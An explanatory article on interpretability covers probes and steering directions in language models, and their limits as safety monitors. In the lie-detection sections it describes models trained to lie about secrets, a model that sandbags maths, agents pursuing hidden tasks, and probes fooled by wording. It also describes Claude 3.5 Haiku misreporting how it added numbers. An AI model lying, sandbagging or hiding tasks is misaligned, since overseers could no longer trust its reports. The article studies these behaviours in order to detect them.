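# Reading and steering directions inside language models, and how much of the model they cover

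## Activations, directions and the questions asked about them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, producing millions of intermediate numbers along the way. Engineers do not choose what these numbers represent, because an automatic training process sets the weights used to compute them. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers mean. Researchers in this field often look for directions, which are patterns across thousands of the numbers that track something recognisable, such as the sentiment of a passage. They can measure how strongly such a pattern is present, and can often change the model's output by adding more of it. In more recent experiments, they ask the model to report its activity along a direction, or to shift it.

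### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of openly available models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. About 28,000 of them are there to improve coverage of non-English languages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

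The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token with many simple units called neurons. Each part computes an output of the same length as the vector and adds it to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running total the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative.

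At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. The middle layers carry out the model's computation. At the last layer, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, multiplying the residual stream by one fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction.

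An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The largest has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers. In the smallest model, a prompt of a hundred tokens, roughly a paragraph, produces about 13 million numbers, counting one activation per token per layer.

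### Directions and readings

There is little reason to expect each of the 4,096 entries to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of activations, adjust every matrix that reads from the residual stream or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Because the individual entries have no special status, researchers look at directions instead.

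A direction is a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the activation. The activation's reading along it is the dot product of the two, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding three times the direction to the activation gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the reading from 2 to 5 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to the direction unchanged. Steering means doing this while the model runs. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction to read. The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 entries, but finding a direction whose reading means something is harder than calculating the reading.

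### Two working assumptions

Researchers usually explain why such directions exist with the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is any property or concept that a researcher might want to measure. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the hypothesis the form most people now use.

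How well this holds depends a great deal on which examples are tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. The survey discusses a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, and a weak version, in which some features are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, which are counterexamples to the strong version. No result could refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those it covers.

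Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of this kind to name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of texts. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained probes on a small network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. They first probed for whether a square held a black or a white piece, and those probes were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the network did represent the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its color.

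Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the hypothesis means. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts two formulations. In the first, each feature corresponds to a single direction. The second requires mathematical linearity, so that doubling a feature doubles its vector and two features together give the sum of their vectors. The circle of weekdays fits neither formulation neatly. It lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to read off a day's position, but neither direction stands for a day, and "twice Tuesday" means nothing. The circle is therefore evidence against one direction per concept, but much weaker evidence against using directions at all.

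The second assumption concerns how many concepts can have their own direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more concepts by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with five feature directions in a plane. If they are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, an activation of one unit along one direction also gives a reading of 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along each of the two far ones, although none of those four features is present.

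Overlap between feature directions is tolerable in a real model for two reasons. First, most features are absent from most tokens, so two overlapping features seldom interfere with each other, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues. Second, high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of only about 0.016. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes that the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. It also warns that a dot product may not be able to recover each feature from an activation, even when the activation is built entirely out of feature directions.

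A direction found from a limited set of examples may also pick up features that happened to occur alongside the intended one, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. If the angry sentences in a sample also tend to be short, the "anger" direction will partly measure sentence length.

Both hypotheses are best treated as working assumptions. Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers invoking the linear hypothesis use it to justify a tool without testing it. This is a bigger problem for arguments that generalize from a few well-behaved directions to the whole model than for results about one direction in one model, which can be judged by their own experiments.

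### Principal components and in-context learning

Some directions come from statistics alone, with no concept attached. Principal components, for example, are computed from the activations for a large set of inputs. The first is the direction along which the activations' readings vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on down to components along which almost nothing changes. A component's variance explained is its share of the total variance. A large share does not make a component meaningful. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues computed principal components from activations on sentences about moral and immoral conduct in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), and most of the components had little or no overlap with the direction that best separated the two kinds of sentence.

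In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown forty film reviews, each followed by a 0 or a 1, will often supply the right digit for a forty-first, though nobody has told it that 1 means favourable. Ji-An and colleagues use this ability to ask a model about its own activations, with labels that come from the model's readings along a chosen direction.

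### Three questions about a direction

Reading a model along a direction and changing the model along that direction are separate achievements. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but only an intervention, in which the researcher alters the activation and watches the output, can show that the rest of the network uses it.

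Another question is how much of the model's computation a direction captures. If activations varied equally across all 4,096 dimensions, a single direction would account for about 0.02% of their variation. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but a direction that represents one concept can still account for only a small share of the total. It may nevertheless have a large effect on behaviour. When Anthropic researchers amplified one learned feature in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, its text turned towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The amount of activity along a direction and its influence on behaviour therefore need to be measured separately.

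A researcher's success in reading or steering a direction is weak evidence about whether the model itself can report or change its activity along that direction. The researcher has a copy of the activation and can compute its dot product with any direction, while the model can use the activation only through its later layers and the tokens it produces. To report the activity, the model needs a later layer that detects it and turns it into words, and it may not have learned to do this in training.

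### How a model added 36 and 59

An addition problem shows how much the researcher's view can differ from the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for its MLP neurons, made of 30 million features that are each rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced which others to produce an answer.

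Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 by two parallel routes. One route estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other route uses only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5, to get 95.

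The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that contains no written sums. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to calculate the year of publication from the volume number and predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

Then they asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features active as when the model was given the sum alone.

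The reply is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9. But nothing in the trace matches the carried 1 or the column of tens, and the reply omits the rough estimate, which is half of the actual method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever circuits produced right answers. Ji-An and colleagues use the same sum to illustrate the difference between carrying out a computation and monitoring it.

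The trace could have missed a carrying step, because the substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly and the team says its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Work on other models makes that a little less likely. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 additions, and the physics and AI institute IAIFI reports that all three store numbers as repeating, wave-like patterns, which would be an odd format for adding column by column as taught in school.

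A true reply would not have shown that the model can inspect itself, either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes. A model can correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to, without drawing on its internal state. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had added by carrying the 1, it might well still have given the same reply because that is how people explain addition.

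## Reading a direction with a probe

A model's account of its own computation can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition was. Researchers who want to know whether a model is lying, or whether a conversation could do harm, therefore have reason to read the activations directly. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding what information each layer of a network holds, and researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Probes are well suited to monitoring because they require almost no extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, and reading one direction adds a single dot product per token.

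### From labelled examples to a direction

For example, the probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) flags conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as when the user wants medical or investment advice.

To get labelled text, the team first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write high-stakes and low-stakes situations, and then messages to go with each, in four languages and a range of tones and lengths. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the team discarded those rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous. They removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

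Next they ran the messages through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80. They chose the layer by cross-validation, training probes on part of the data and checking them on the rest.

A message of 50 tokens produces 50 activations at that layer, each with 8,192 numbers, but the monitor needs one score for the whole message. The simplest solution is to average the activations and read the result, which gives the same score as reading every token and averaging the readings. Using only the last token worked poorly. An "attention" probe, which has a second learned direction that sets how much weight each token gets, did slightly better than plain averaging.

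That leaves the direction itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, uses both of the common methods. One subtracts one class mean from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the training examples that have the property, and μ₀ is the average of those that lack it. The probe flags an activation h if w · h is above a threshold. The same subtraction produces persona vectors, directions for character traits that researchers use in steering. The other method is logistic regression, which computes a probability:

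P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. With either method, dividing w by its length gives a direction in the usual sense and only rescales the threshold.

Suppose activations had three dimensions instead of 8,192, and the deceptive examples averaged (3, 1, 0) and the honest ones (1, 1, 0). The difference is (2, 0, 0), so the direction is (1, 0, 0). The class means have scores of 3 and 1 along it, and a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2. A new activation of (2.5, 4, −1) scores 2.5, so the probe flags it as deceptive. An activation of (2.5, 400, 70) would get the same score, because the second and third coordinates have no effect. Both class means have a 1 in the second coordinate, so the 4 may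 well be a sign that the new input is unlike the training examples, but the probe cannot detect this.

Logistic regression can classify the new activation differently. Suppose that within each class the first two numbers tend to rise and fall together, for reasons unrelated to deception. Subtracting part of the second number from the first then cancels some of this noise, so logistic regression might learn weights in the proportions (1, −0.5, 0). With these weights, the class means score 2.5 and 0.5, with a midpoint of 1.5, and the new activation scores 0.5, the same as an average honest example. Both probes could separate the training examples well and still classify an unusual input differently.

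### Scores and thresholds

A probe can flag something harmless or miss a real case, and moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

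McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic messages from GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and mental-health posts. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of such monitors.

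Suppose 1,000 conversations out of 100,000 are high-stakes. This probe would catch 430 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so about seven in ten of its alarms would be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a first filter, with a language model as a second monitor to recheck the uncertain cases. The combination did better than either part alone for every monitor they tried except the strongest.

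A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. If every score drops by the same amount on new data, the AUROC stays the same, but all the real cases may fall below the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an extreme example from a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 real cases. According to the paper, 38 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

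Updating the model can cause similar problems. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold but had little effect on the AUROC, so rechecking the AUROC missed most of the failures. Re-estimating the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

### Probes for lies

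In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of examples in which the model had instructions to be honest or to deceive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. The method as described averages the token scores within each ordinary reply and takes the 99th percentile of those averages, but the code took the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled across replies. With the threshold corrected, recall on a role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

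Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 models, from 2 billion to about a trillion weights. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so they kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

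These models lied because a prompt told or pressured them to. A model that has learned a secret in training is closer to what safety researchers worry about, so the team trained 13 such models. One behaves as if it knows the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, but denies having any information about her gender when asked. The model states the secret in its written reasoning, which is the team's main evidence that the denial is a lie.

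The probes did much worse on these models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still picked up some signal, and part of the drop in accuracy came from a badly placed threshold. A new probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65 in balanced accuracy. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

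The probes could have failed because of the training or because of the type of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the prompt of a model without that training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe performed at chance there too, so it did not work on this type of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline.

More training data seems to help a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half containing a false statement, and trained probes on up to about 153,000 of them. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. On the largest Qwen model they tried, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also tested eight models trained to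 have secrets, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of these models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two whose secrets concerned gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at maths.

This is good evidence that activations carry information about lying, but weaker evidence that a single direction does. The probe in the tests with secrets is a small transformer that reads six layers at once. In the agent test, a simpler ensemble of linear probes came within 0.05 of the best AUROC on most of the larger models, but on one it reached only 0.89 against 0.98. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models with secrets whether they had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. So for these models, much of the information the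 probe found was also present in the output probabilities.

### Wording and other shortcuts

A researcher cannot tell from a good score alone what a probe has learned. Even after McKenzie and colleagues had filtered out telltale words, their probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". When they removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the question.

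The natural control for a probe is a classifier given only the text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It did less well on sentiment, where negation can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not bad". If such a classifier does about as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that it has found anything deeper than word counts.

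A more direct test is to change a prompt's content while keeping its form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detected harmful requests with over 98% accuracy on held-out examples from their training datasets. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one set of these harmless prompts, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B still flagged about 79% as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the prompts, the probe correctly classified 96% as harmless, which suggests it had mostly learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request.

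Other probes perform better. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict three labels describing the capabilities that a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three text-only classifiers. But its accuracy on ordinary requests was 94%, so wording probably helped it too.

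Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a lie-detection probe on two models that give identical denials of a secret goal. The denial is true for one model and false for the other, so no reader could tell them apart from the text alone. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models had different training, so the probe might in principle have picked up on that difference instead of the lie. The main test with secrets makes this less likely, because there the probe had to separate true from false denials by the same model.

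Probes can also rely on shortcuts other than wording. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Many failed, particularly when true and false answers followed the same prompt, so that the probes could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying depends on the definition of lying, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs might be right under some definitions.

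The other tests avoid most of this difficulty. In one, the model has to put its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will get these backwards. The remaining two tests separate truth from how likely the text is and from what a character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Since all nine probes are linear, the choice of training examples seems to have been the main problem.

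A probe with many adjustable weights may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher trains a second probe on labels assigned at random, for instance one arbitrary label per word, and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is the real probe's selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a version of this check to test whether probes were relying on an activation's position in the text. It shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

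### New data

Testing a probe on held-out examples from its training dataset doesn't reveal most of these shortcuts, because those examples contain them too. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one probe for Llama 3.1 70B was trained on ordinary instructions and one collection of forbidden questions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples from those sources but caught only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in another collection, HarmBench.

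A high average can also hide poor performance on some cases. The lie detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. But in over 90% of the deceptive responses, the model had been instructed to deceive. When it deceived without an instruction, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the training data. Spontaneous deception matters most for a monitor, so the overall AUROC is close to useless for judging these detectors as monitors.

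There may also be no general deception direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception in Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and compared their scores. Some pairs of scores rose and fell together, in other pairs one rose as the other fell, and some were almost unrelated. A probe could therefore detect one type of deception quite accurately and still miss another.

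### Information the model may not use

Even when a probe passes all of these tests, the model may not use the information that the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing information from BERT, an early language model, and measuring how much worse it became at predicting words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt the model's predictions. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), their method supports the conclusion that a model uses a property only if removing the property does more damage than removing the same amount of random information, and putting it back restores most of the performance.

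The removal has to be complete, but many researchers ablate only the probe's own direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, ablating its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second copy. The model's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, but either way the researcher hasn't learned whether the model needs y.

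Jiang found that this happens in practice. In small transformers that track how deeply brackets are nested, ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a newly trained probe still read the depth perfectly. The remedy is to repeatedly train a probe and remove its direction until no linear probe beats chance. In two pretrained models, removing all the directions found this way reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of these models, ablating a single direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%, which would have made the information seem irrelevant. The method can still miss information that the model stores in a form no linear probe can read.

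Even if a model uses the information, the probe may be reading parts of the activation that have little to do with the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. They ranked these directions, called features, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 on the two lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would have given fewer than one. Ablating features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

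A direction that a probe has found may not be useful for correcting the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along directions from probes for hallucination, a model's tendency to make up facts. The steering corrected no answers in any of them.

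## Changing behaviour by writing along a direction

Steering with hallucination probes failed, but pushing along other directions can greatly change a model's behaviour. Researchers have made models more honest, more flattering or more willing to play a character this way. The result depends on how they found the direction, how hard they push and which inputs they test. Even a successful push is weaker evidence about the model's own computation than it may seem.

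### Steering, ablation and the coordinate swap

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the reading goes up or down. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

h → h − (v · h)v

In the probe example, deceptive examples had an average reading of 3 along the direction (1, 0, 0), and honest ones had an average of 1. Steering the activation (2.5, 4, −1) from that example with α = −1.5 gives (1, 4, −1), which has the same reading as an average honest example. Ablating the direction gives (0, 4, −1), whose reading of 0 is below both averages, so removing a "deception" direction does not simply make the activation look honest. Both operations leave the other two coordinates unchanged.

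A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the formula, in which V is a matrix with the two directions as its columns:

c = V†h

h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two directions that add up to the closest match to the activation h, and σ swaps those amounts. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0.5, −1). The amounts are 3 and 0.5, so the swap gives (0.5, 3, −1).

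The pseudoinverse matters when the directions overlap. If the second direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation with 3 units of the first and 0.5 of the second is (3.3, 0.4, −1). Its readings are 3.3 and 2.3, because each reading also includes part of the other direction. The pseudoinverse recovers the true amounts, 3 and 0.5, and swapping them gives (2.3, 2.4, −1). The researcher doesn't have to choose a strength, since both amounts come from the activation. One such swap made Claude Sonnet 4.5 name rugby instead of soccer.

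### From contrasting prompts to a steering direction

Researchers usually get a steering direction as they would for a difference-of-means probe, by subtracting the mean activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. The technique spread in 2023. Turner and colleagues called it activation engineering, and Zou and colleagues called it representation engineering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, treats these as two names for one approach. Zou and colleagues' method instead uses the first principal component of the differences between random pairs of activations.

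The researcher then has to decide where to add the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set of choices. The researchers compared activations at the start of the response between prompts where the model's response derailed and prompts where it did not. They computed the direction from half of the 100 prompts and tested it on the other half. They chose layer 40 because a probe could detect the difference well there and half the network remained to act on the change. They added the direction at every token position and always took the model's most probable next token, so that random sampling could not cause any differences. They also did a run with α = 0 to check whether the software alone changed the responses.

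A suitable strength α depends on how large the activations are, which varies between models and layers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, therefore express the strength relative to the average length of the activations at the layer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set it by multiplying the largest reading in their data by one of 14 factors. They pick the best factor for each concept on half of the test instructions and report the score on the other half, which keeps the choice of strength from inflating the score.

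### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues turned this procedure into a standard pipeline for character traits such as malice, sycophancy (excessive agreeableness) and a tendency to make things up. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The researcher writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of responses to the trait-inducing prompts, minus the same average for the suppressing prompts. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer to find a good one.

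A response's reading along a trait's vector estimates how strongly the trait is present, and adding the same vector strengthens the trait. According to Lu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also showed that further training can shift a model's character along these directions, often in ways its developers did not expect.

Izawa and colleagues reran the pipeline on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for six traits, including humour and chronic helplessness. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Adding a trait's vector strengthened the trait and subtracting it weakened the trait, but large changes in either direction made the text less coherent. Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, perhaps because an extremely malicious or helpless character is further from how the model normally writes.

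The usual test of general ability is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's writing had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that steering is harmless, because the model can still pick the right option from a list when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

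Part of the damage from steering seems to depend on where the vector is added. Each attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, and Izawa and colleagues found three heads in one layer of each model that contribute most to the persona vectors. Steering only these heads produced the traits with much less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream.

Lu and colleagues used similar methods to test how well a reading predicts behaviour. They had three models answer questions as the default assistant and as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation over the characters from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. They then recorded each model's reading along this axis during 2,750 opening turns in which it played a character, and followed each turn with harmful questions.

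The correlation between the first reading and the later rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. At the other end the reading is less informative, because it measures how far the model has moved from its usual character and gives little information about which character it has taken on. For example, the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

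To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading τ:

h → h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

With τ = 3, the activation (2.5, 4, −1) becomes (3, 4, −1), while an activation with a reading of 3 or more stays as it is. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of readings over 912,000 responses, which is close to the default assistant's average, and applied this minimum in 8 adjacent layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the benefit elsewhere may be somewhat smaller. Most activations already had readings above the minimum and so were left unchanged, which may explain why this intervention did so much less harm than adding a fixed vector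 everywhere.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Asking the model for a behaviour is simpler than steering, and so is fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further on examples. Wu and colleagues compared both with steering on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 9B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, answering the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

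| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

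Prompting clearly performed best. The difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. The earlier logistic-regression weights, (1, −0.5, 0), illustrate a possible reason. The second weight improves detection by cancelling noise, but steering along that direction also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

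Later work has improved on some of these results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark results understated how well sparse autoencoders can steer. When they used labelled examples to select and label the features, steering with those features did nearly as well as LoRA. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced A-PSR, a method that steers at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token to imitate the effect of a prompt. It beat prompting on both parts of the benchmark that the paper reports. It did so because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant.

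A broader benchmark, SteerScope, measures that trade-off. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measuring knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse as well as fluency and relevance. Any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average.

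On the 2B model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01, each on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31, but lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07. The difference of means raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. Unlike a prompt, steering has a strength that can be adjusted continuously. Neither benchmark tested a model above 9 billion weights. In AxBench, prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while most steering methods gained little or nothing, so there is no sign that steering improves relative to prompting as models get larger.

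### Inputs on which steering fails or backfires

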